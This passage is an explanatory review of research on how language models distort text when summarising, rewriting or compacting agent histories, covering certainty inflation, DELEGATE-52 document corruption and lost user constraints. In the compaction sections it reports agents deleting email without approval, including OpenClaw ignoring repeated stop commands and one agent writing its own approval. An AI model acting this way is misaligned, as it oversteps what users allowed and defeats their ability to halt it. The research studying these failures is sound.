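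Belem and colleagues also had models rewrite single scientific findings as newspaper sentences. Of these sentences, 44% to 75% expressed a different level of certainty from the original finding, compared with 24% of the sentences journalists wrote about the same findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists may have had other sources and aims.

Two of Peters and Chin-Yee's results did not carry over to these single sentences. Here, temperature 0 made changes in certainty more common, by 9% to 20%, and instructions helped. In ordinary paraphrases, 26.7% of findings came out more certain than the original. Telling the models to preserve the meaning and add nothing unsupported reduced this to 24.6%, and telling them to preserve the certainty as well reduced it to 19.4%. About 40% of the paraphrases still differed from the source, but claims were weakened about as often as they were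 strengthened. *CalBrief* (2026), which used only 16 sets of papers, found that explicit rules for matching conclusions to the evidence made models too cautious, which can also mislead readers.

Researchers don't yet know why models sound more certain than their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Belem and colleagues tested another explanation, that models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

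Models may also drop some kinds of hedge more than others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), models that shortened the transcripts of Japanese medical videos cut conversational expressions of doubt more than formal ones. Checking only for words like "may" and "possibly" could therefore miss much of the loss.

Hedges are becoming rarer in the sources too. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the arrival of language models. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed. This is consistent with researchers using models to write their abstracts, but doesn't prove it.

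In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1 to 3 on several kinds of accuracy. The models averaged 2.73 for reporting statistics correctly but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that the trial record didn't support.

The most recent test covers research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) checked the main conclusions of such reports against the cited documents. One model searched the documents for support, another looked for exceptions and contrary results, and a judge scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

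| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, across four sets of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 25–27% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because combining many sources is harder than summarising one, and a conclusion can fail here for ignoring contrary evidence in another document. But they show that newer systems still have the problem. OpenAI's models did best in this study, although they widened claims more than Claude in Peters and Chin-Yee's.

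### Correlations turned into causes

One of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples is a study of healthy habits in women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. The abstract states that each additional habit "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that each one "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the more important change is from a correlation to a cause. Women with healthier habits may differ in other ways that also affect their risk.

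*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a scale that separates the two changes. A finding can state no relationship, a correlation, a conditional cause ("X might cause Y") or a plain cause, and a rewritten version exaggerates if it moves up the scale. ChatGPT-4o's sentence moved from a correlation to a plain cause. Replacing "was associated" with "is associated" would have left it as a correlation, although Peters and Chin-Yee code both changes the same way.

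Professional science writers ran into the same error. SciPak, the press team of *Science* and its sister journals, sends reporters short summaries of new papers. From December 2023, it spent about a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write them. *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025) concludes that the chatbot "did not meet SciPak's standards". One paper had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, which went away in adulthood. Eisenstadt, who led the test, recalls in *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, published on The Last Word on Nothing, that ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". ChatGPT made errors of this kind a few times.

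The *Science* team had ChatGPT summarise about 64 papers using three prompts each, one of them based on the team's own template for press summaries. Eisenstadt explains in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the average scores for whether a summary was compelling and usable were between 2 and 3 out of 5. ChatGPT did better on review articles, where a human author had already interpreted the research. It called studies "groundbreaking" so often that the team eventually added an instruction not to.

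The test is weaker evidence than Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The judges were the writers whose work ChatGPT was imitating, and they knew which summaries were their own. The test also ended before the team could try reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Eisenstadt acknowledges the bias but defends the choice of judges. If a summary doesn't mention that a study was done in mice, only someone who has read the paper will notice.

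## Changes of meaning when models rewrite without being asked to shorten

A model that summarises a text both cuts and rewords it, so it is hard to tell which changed the meaning. Experiments in which models aren't asked to shorten the text show how much rewording alone changes the meaning. Dropping a hedge shortens a sentence, but Belem and colleagues found that length did not fully explain why the models' versions sounded more certain than their sources. When models only had to paraphrase a single scientific finding, they had little reason to cut anything, yet 38% to 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty, depending on the model.

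Other researchers have tested longer texts. They had models revise essays, reorganise working documents, and paraphrase or translate the same passage many times over.

### Student essays revised by models

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. An expert commented on each draft, and the students then revised their essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

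The models received five different instructions: make a general revision, revise the grammar, make what the paper calls "minimal" edits, expand the essay, and complete it from its first paragraph. The last two required new content.

The researchers turned each draft and its revision into embeddings and plotted them on a two-dimensional map to see how far the revision had moved from the draft. The students' revisions moved short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved further and nearly all in the same direction, into an area of the map that contained none of the students' essays. In the general revisions, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude moved them least.

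One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America is not ready for self-driving cars. The sentence contained no grammatical error, but Claude, which had the instruction about grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America must wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently. Claude's version reverses the student's comparison and no longer makes sense, because it gives a point in favour of the cars as the reason America is not ready for them.

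GPT-5 mini's general revision of another essay kept the conclusion but changed the balance of the argument. The student listed four objections to self-driving cars, including lost profits in other industries, before concluding in favour of the cars. The model reduced all four to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation, so a reader of the revision alone learns much less about why people disagree.

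### Changed meaning or changed style?

Abdulhai and colleagues treat distance on the map as a change in meaning, but some of it must be a change in style. An embedding depends on wording as well as subject, and all 86 essays had the same subject. If a model made informal English formal without changing any arguments, the essays could still all move in the same direction. Conversely, exchanging "perks" and "cons" reverses a claim but barely changes the wording, so it would probably move an essay very little.

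The instructions explain some of the distance too. The paper describes the minimal edits as "only necessary corrections", but the prompt in its appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model that obeys this will change most of the sentences. The shifts below are for models that did not see the expert's comments:

| Instruction | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
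| Revise for grammar | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| "Minimal" | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The expert's comments also affected the rewrites, since they addressed claims, evidence and reasoning as well as language. Measured with a second kind of embedding, adding the comments to the grammar instruction roughly tripled the shift, from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini. The models were probably acting on the comments about content, although the instruction mentioned only grammar. The main comparisons all included the comments, which may explain why Claude rewrote the sentence about perks and cons. Changes the expert suggested are not drift, because someone asked for them.

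The paper's other measurements don't depend on embeddings. One compares how often two texts use each word. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and rises as they diverge. The students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.48, and the three models' "minimal" revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62. In general revisions, the models also used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students changed the frequency of most word types by less than 5%.

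Changes such as fewer pronouns are mainly signs of a more formal style, and the essay can still make the same argument. But content can disappear along with the informal wording. When asked to expand an essay, Gemini removed the student's comparison of self-driving cars with the film *Back to the Future*.

A count of the essays whose position changed would be better evidence, but Abdulhai and colleagues give one only for a separate experiment, in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. According to a model judge, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no access to one. But the participants were writing new essays. They also chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with.

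The researchers write that models "frequently" changed the conclusions of the essays about cars, even when making minimal or grammar edits, but they support this only with examples. The study shows that models rewrite far more than students do, and that a model can alter an argument when asked only to correct grammar. It does not establish how often this happens.

### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

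A revised essay is hard to mark because it has no single correct version. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this problem with round trips. Their test, DELEGATE-52, pairs each editing request with another that undoes it. In one case, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges the files into one list ordered by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original accounts.

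Some edits would destroy information needed to reverse them, such as the original order of the sections. The instructions for these edits require the model to record that information in a separate file.

Each round trip starts from the previous one's output, so errors can build up. A full test has ten round trips, or 20 edits. Most documents come with fewer than ten pairs of requests, so the test repeats some pairs.

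Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that extracts the content of the original and final texts and compares it, because a word-by-word comparison would penalise harmless changes. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients with their amounts (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms or listing the ingredients in another order does not. Writing these programs takes much more work than using a generic similarity score or a model judge, but those agreed only moderately with the programs' results.

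The test has 310 cases across 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each case consists of a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and related files that the model doesn't need. The extra files make the test more realistic, since people often give a model more material than a task requires, but they also make it harder. GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8% without them.

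### Scores after ten round trips

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The last column of the table shows the final score each model would have had if it had lost the same share of the content on every round trip as on the first.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | With constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
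| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 0% |

The top three models lost 25 points on average, and the paper describes this loss as corrupting 25% of the content. The figure depends on how each program weights the parts of a document, so it does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

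The loss slowed as the test went on. A constant loss of 5.8% per round trip would have left Claude Opus with a score of about 55% after ten round trips (0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55), but it scored 73.1%. It lost 20.5 points in the first five round trips and 6.4 in the last five.

Repeated edits are probably part of the reason. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 made the same pair of edits ten times, and its score fell from 94.0% after the first round trip to 87.1% after the tenth. With a mixture of edits, it fell from 94.7% to 66.9%. Once an edit has removed a detail, repeating it can't remove that detail again, but a different edit may damage something else. Laban and colleagues expect the main test would have shown greater losses if every edit had been new.

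The damage is also uneven, which the averages don't show. At least 80% of each model's losses came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by ten points or more. About half of Claude Opus's tests and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's included no such drop. The best models often returned a document nearly intact several times and then seriously damaged it in one round trip.

A good first result is weak evidence that later edits will go well. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but Kimi scored 16 points higher by the end.

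Longer documents were damaged more. In a smaller test with five fields and no extra files, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. When Laban and colleagues extended the main test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%.

Tools might be expected to help, because a model that can run code or edit part of a file doesn't have to write out the whole document again. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse:

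| Model | Final score without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

Even with tools, the models wrote out many of the files directly instead of editing them with code. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for only 10%. Using tools also meant processing two to five times as much text, which can itself cause mistakes. Few of the tasks suited a short program, because Laban and colleagues had deliberately chosen edits that require understanding the document.

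### Deleted content and altered content

Laban and colleagues also asked how much of the damage was missing content and how much was wrong content. For 38 of the fields, they counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after the edits, and divided the loss as follows:

coverage = elements in the final version / elements in the original (at most 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

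Suppose a recipe has 20 ingredients and steps, 18 remain after rewriting, and the score is 0.75. Coverage is 0.9, so 0.10 of the 0.25 loss counts as deletion and the other 0.15 as corruption.

By this measure, the weakest models mainly deleted content. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the stronger models' documents, most elements were still there but some were wrong. A person who checks only that every section and row is present would miss most of the damage in these documents.

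The method can mistake a deletion for an alteration. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the number of ingredients stays the same, so the method counts the whole loss as corruption. A second analysis labelled individual failures by type and found a much smaller difference between models. Deletions made up 28% of the failures for Claude Opus and 43% for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o's failures were therefore more often alterations than deletions, although deletions accounted for most of the content it lost. The two results are compatible if its deletions were unusually large.

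### Round trips and ordinary prose

The score for a round trip combines the errors of two edits and cannot separate them. If both edits did equal damage, Claude Opus would have preserved about 97% of the content in each of its first two edits, since 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94. The damage may not be equal, because merging several files correctly could be harder than splitting one.

A high score can also be misleading, because a model that makes only half the requested changes has less to undo. Laban and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 rate more than 12,000 edits. It rated about 94% as attempts at the task, but 17% as carrying out only part of the instruction, so the scores may be slightly too high.

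Many of the documents are structured data or code, so the test provides limited evidence about prose. Models handled structured data and code best. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on documents from science and engineering and 89.9% on everyday ones. It did better on repetitive documents and worse on those that read like ordinary prose, though both effects were small. A test that used only prose might therefore have produced lower scores.

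The edits themselves, such as splitting, sorting and converting a document, are less like an editor's work on prose, and they give a model many chances to put something in the wrong place. Because every edit must be reversible, the test also excludes requests such as "improve the style", which have many acceptable results. Claude Opus's 73.1% therefore doesn't estimate how much of a report would remain after 20 rounds of polishing. It does show that a model has difficulty keeping all of a document's content even when the task doesn't require it to leave anything out.

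Microsoft Research's May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of overall ability. It also says that the researchers' simple tools do not represent commercial systems, which can reduce such errors by checking the work between steps. This is plausible, particularly if most of the damage comes from a few large failures that a check could catch, but the follow-up gives no scores for such systems.

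No scores for newer models seem to have been published. They would probably be higher, judging by the rise in the final score from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

### Paraphrasing or translating the same text repeatedly

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate short passages from news articles, book summaries and film scripts into another language and back into English, up to 100 times. They told the models in the prompt to preserve all the original meaning.

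One passage begins with a lorry driver who received a fine after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back:

| Round | What the English version reports |
|---|---|
| 2 | A stone slab fell off the lorry and damaged a car worth up to £50,000. |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a large rock fell off it. |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. |
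| 100 | A small car received the compensation. |

The text no longer described the car as a write-off by the second round of rewriting, and by the tenth it gave the figure for the car's value as the amount of the fine.

Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy by splitting each version into separate claims and having a model check them against the original. Accuracy fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round passed through both languages and switched between two models at random, only about 6% of the claims agreed with the original by the tenth round. These figures cover only the claims in the new version, so they don't count omissions.

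The researchers also had the models repeatedly paraphrase 30 news articles in English, again telling them to preserve the full meaning. The wording quickly diverged from the original, while accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Translation therefore cannot be the only cause of the decline. However, the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and current models would probably do much better.

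Some chains of rewriting stabilise. With the temperature close to zero, the accuracy of Llama's French translations fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) includes examples in which GPT-4o mini's translations through French soon stop changing or alternate between two nearly identical versions. Other chains, in which a model repeatedly rephrases a text, keep drifting. A text that has stopped changing may still be inaccurate, because the model can keep reproducing an early mistake.

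Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase the same sentence five times. With scientific findings, most changes in certainty came in the first paraphrase. With sentences from radiology reports, the models' versions became more certain over the rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain hardly changed for any model.

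The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific findings, so a model had more of them to remove. One report gives chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray shows, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presents it as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might stop looking for other causes.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. In single paraphrases of radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 27.4% of cases, compared with 29.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed it in 19.0%, more than GPT-5.4 mini's 11.1%. The difference between the Claude models was larger when they rewrote scientific findings as news, with Haiku changing the certainty in 74.8% of cases and Opus in 55.7%.

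These results matter when condensing a document in several passes, because each version may be close to the previous one but far from the source. Each version therefore has to be compared with the source. Starting each attempt from the original prevents one attempt's errors from passing into the next.

Repeated summarising loses far more. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. They asked each time for "the important parts", so the model was expected to leave things out, as it is when an agent repeatedly compacts its history. On average, 8.8 of 26 details in the article survived, and most losses came in the first 20 calls. Central names and facts tended to last, while hedges, quotations and survey figures soon disappeared.

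In related experiments with the same prompt, texts that began with very different levels of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence, so a long chain of summaries doesn't always make claims sound more certain. Readers rated texts that had been through 100 steps as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

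## Instructions lost when agents shorten their own history

An AI agent that works for hours may summarise its own history many times. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. An agent's history can fill this window quickly because it includes the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and the contents of every file or email the agent has opened. Compaction then frees space by replacing most or all of the history with a summary.

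### What compaction keeps and discards

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the usual trigger as a simple condition:

ℓ(H) ≥ αL

Here ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window, and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. With a window of 128,000 tokens and an α of 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 0.9 by default. Other systems start compaction at a fixed number of tokens.

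One of these is Anthropic's service for developers who build on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's guide, *Compaction*, the service triggers at 150,000 tokens by default. Claude then writes a summary, and from the next request onwards the service drops everything before the summary. Under the default prompt, the summary should provide continuity "so you can continue to make progress towards solving the task" and contain anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention rules that the user has set.

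Developers can write their own summary prompt or keep the latest messages word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a custom prompt if the default summary drops something that a later step needs. But a developer may not notice the loss until the agent has acted.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's email and calendar, limits how much of the history its summarising model receives. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the limit is 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. Half of that space goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older ones. If those older messages don't all fit, OpenClaw picks some at even intervals, so an early instruction may never reach the summarising model. The full history stays on disk, but the agent's model no longer receives it. OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save important notes to files before its history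 is summarised.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote on X that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. She said the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction and then began deleting her email (quoted in Willison, 2026).

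Her screenshots show that she asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent later apologised and wrote her rule into a memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

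Yue's explanation is plausible, but she doesn't seem to have published the summary the agent was working from. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop.

People exaggerated the story as they retold it. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker as saying that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". The most drastic command in the screenshots applied only to email from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep.

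### Repeating the incident with 460 emails

Wang and colleagues built an experiment around the incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the agent's history was compacted once it passed 100,000. After that, the agent received only a short message such as "Keep going."

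The researchers produced 20 compacted histories and continued each with five differently worded messages, for a total of 100 sessions. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted email without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule requiring approval. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

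The summariser used OpenClaw's prompt, which comes from an agent framework called Pi. The prompt has a section for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user", but only 25 of the 100 sessions used a summary that kept the rule. Agents deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The 25 sessions came from only five summaries, and sessions that share a summary aren't independent, so these percentages are less certain than they look.

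The comparison between 0 and 30 doesn't isolate the effect of losing the rule either. An agent still reading through a mailbox has less reason to delete anything than one that is most of the way through, and no group of agents continued without compaction. The comparison between 30 and 13 isolates the effect better, since both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes. It shows that the missing rule caused many of the deletions.

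It also shows that having the rule is not always enough. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summary may have contributed to such failures. In the session printed in the paper, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, so it added unsupported content as well as omitting information.

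### Planting rules in long histories

A single rule in a single mailbox can't show how common the problem is, so Wang and colleagues built a larger test called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, or standing instructions, of five types:

| Type | What it limits | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but let me send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never write my phone number in a file |
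| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good answers it picks | Give measurements in metric units |
| Output | The form of the response | Reply only in bullet points |

They added each constraint to the user's first message in 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens for each of three kinds of work: tool use, research and chat. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the constraint from the summary. It agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries that both assessed.

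| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
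| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's main figure, 17% retention, is the plain average of these 24 results and doesn't describe any of the methods well. The first two methods were almost certain to lose the constraint. One discards the beginning of the history, where the constraint was, and LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting words, had to reduce 100,000 tokens to 500. Summaries by the three open models kept 9% of the constraints on average, and those by GPT-5.4 mini kept 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long.

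The chat histories were the hardest and the most artificial. Each joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a constraint from the first would look out of place in a summary of the rest. The open models lost at least four in five constraints even in the research histories, which came from single sessions, apart from the longer ones for GPT-5.4 mini.

### Length, position and wording

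Summaries of long histories were hardly longer than summaries of short ones. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b summarised a tool-use history of 10,000 tokens in 672 tokens and one of 100,000 in 857. Models that shorten meeting transcripts also tend to have a default length, but the effect is more severe here because the longer history is cut to less than a hundredth of its length. Retention of instructions reached about 90% for the shortest tool-use histories and fell as the histories grew.

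Constraints near the end of the history survived more often. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints at the beginning of a tool-use history, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the rate to 59% for constraints at the beginning, but only to 81% for those at the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival depends on the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary, which comes at the end.

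Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive by wording it carefully. Constraints that began with "This is an important constraint" or "For the rest of this session" survived in 36% to 38% of these histories, compared with 24% for those with neither phrase. Using both phrases was no better than using one. Repeating a constraint also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions, though few users would want to repeat themselves that often.

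The researchers also tested 126 constraints from real software requests people had written on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One was to ignore certain error messages about tracing. At best, 28.6% of the constraints were retained, although this test didn't include GPT-5.4 mini. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the constraints, because agents sometimes restated them while working.

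### Effective retention

A constraint can survive in a summary and still have no influence on the agent. It can also disappear without any visible effect, because the agent would have behaved that way anyway. *Effective retention* measures the influence on behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave a model a situation with two possible responses, one of which broke the constraint, and compared how often it chose the compliant one:

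ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

c_comp is the compliance rate after compaction. c_full is the rate with the full history if nobody ever gave the constraint, and c_ub is the rate if the constraint comes straight after the summary.

Suppose a model chooses the compliant response 50% of the time without the constraint, 60% after compaction and 90% when the constraint follows the summary. Effective retention is (60 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.25. Most of the 60% compliance after compaction would have occurred without the constraint, so that rate alone overstates how well the constraint was retained.

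These are the actual results for tool use, with gpt-oss-120b answering the questions and also writing the summaries from the Pi prompt:

| What the model had in front of it | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% |
| Full history with the constraint at the beginning | 65.1% |
| Summary of that history | 60.7% |
| Summary followed by the constraint | 98.4% |

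Effective retention is 14.6 / 52.3, or 0.28. The paper calls a score of 1 "lossless", but even the full history would score only 19.0 / 52.3, or 0.36. Most of the shortfall in this case therefore comes from the distance between the constraint and the question, not from compaction. Qwen3 30B complied more often when it answered from summaries that gpt-oss-120b had written using Anthropic's prompt (59.8%) than when it answered from the full history (45.7%).

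An effective retention slightly above zero doesn't prove that any constraint survived. LLMLingua-2 preserved none of the constraints in the tool-use histories but has an effective retention of 0.075. The baseline uses the full history, and shortening the text may itself change the model's choices. A summary of a history without the constraint would be a better baseline.

Compaction looks more harmful when the model is free to act. In a test of six constraints, the model could write any response or call tools such as email. It complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, little more than the 27.8% without any constraint. When the constraint came after the summary, the model complied in 99.7% of cases.

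### Good scores with missing rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction often has no measurable effect on long tasks, even though it loses so much. They gave agents three kinds of task that take hours: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

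Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, each scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.4's scores held steady even though it compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. But on the research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The study used only a few tasks, with two runs for each setting, and the results for model training varied too much to support a conclusion.

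Agents that rebuilt a program had three rules: they must not copy the original, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. The first summary of a run omitted 0.92 of these rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule is unlikely to return.

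| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Some of the rise over a run may come from a change in which models are being averaged. Claude lost the fewest rules and usually compacted less often than the other two, so it probably contributes little to the later averages.

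### Why agents can finish the task without the rules

The two studies are compatible because a task score doesn't measure whether a rule survives summarising. An agent rebuilding a program saves its work in files, so if a summary leaves out which functions are finished, the agent can check the code. But the rule against using the internet appeared only in the first message, and if a summary omits it, the agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

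Whether an agent can recover information therefore depends on where it is stored. An agent could recover a user's rule as easily as a fact if the rule were in a file it regularly read. Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole history to disk before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Task scores did not improve, and the paper doesn't report whether any agent used the file to recover a rule.

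Real sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, and extracted 269 instructions that still applied when compaction took place. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The last two rates are based on small samples, however. Only 39 instructions were about how to work, and the summaries omitted about 14 of them.

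Overall, 81% of the instructions in these sessions survived (about 75% according to a second model judge), compared with 17% in CONPACT. The largest group of instructions described the product itself, which any useful summary has to mention. Wang and colleagues planted constraints that had little to do with the surrounding work, and mostly used weaker models. Compaction can fail badly under such difficult conditions, but a user of a good coding agent can probably expect a survival rate closer to 81% than to 17%.

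It is less clear how often omitting a rule from a summary leads an agent to break it. In the program-building task, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that had omitted it and 0.3% of those that had kept it. In the real sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 omitted instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance, as Salle and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's violations mostly had another cause, since in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it had already broken one before the first compaction. The best evidence that a missing rule changes behaviour is still the inbox experiment, which used a weaker model.

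### Notes that collapsed in a single rewrite

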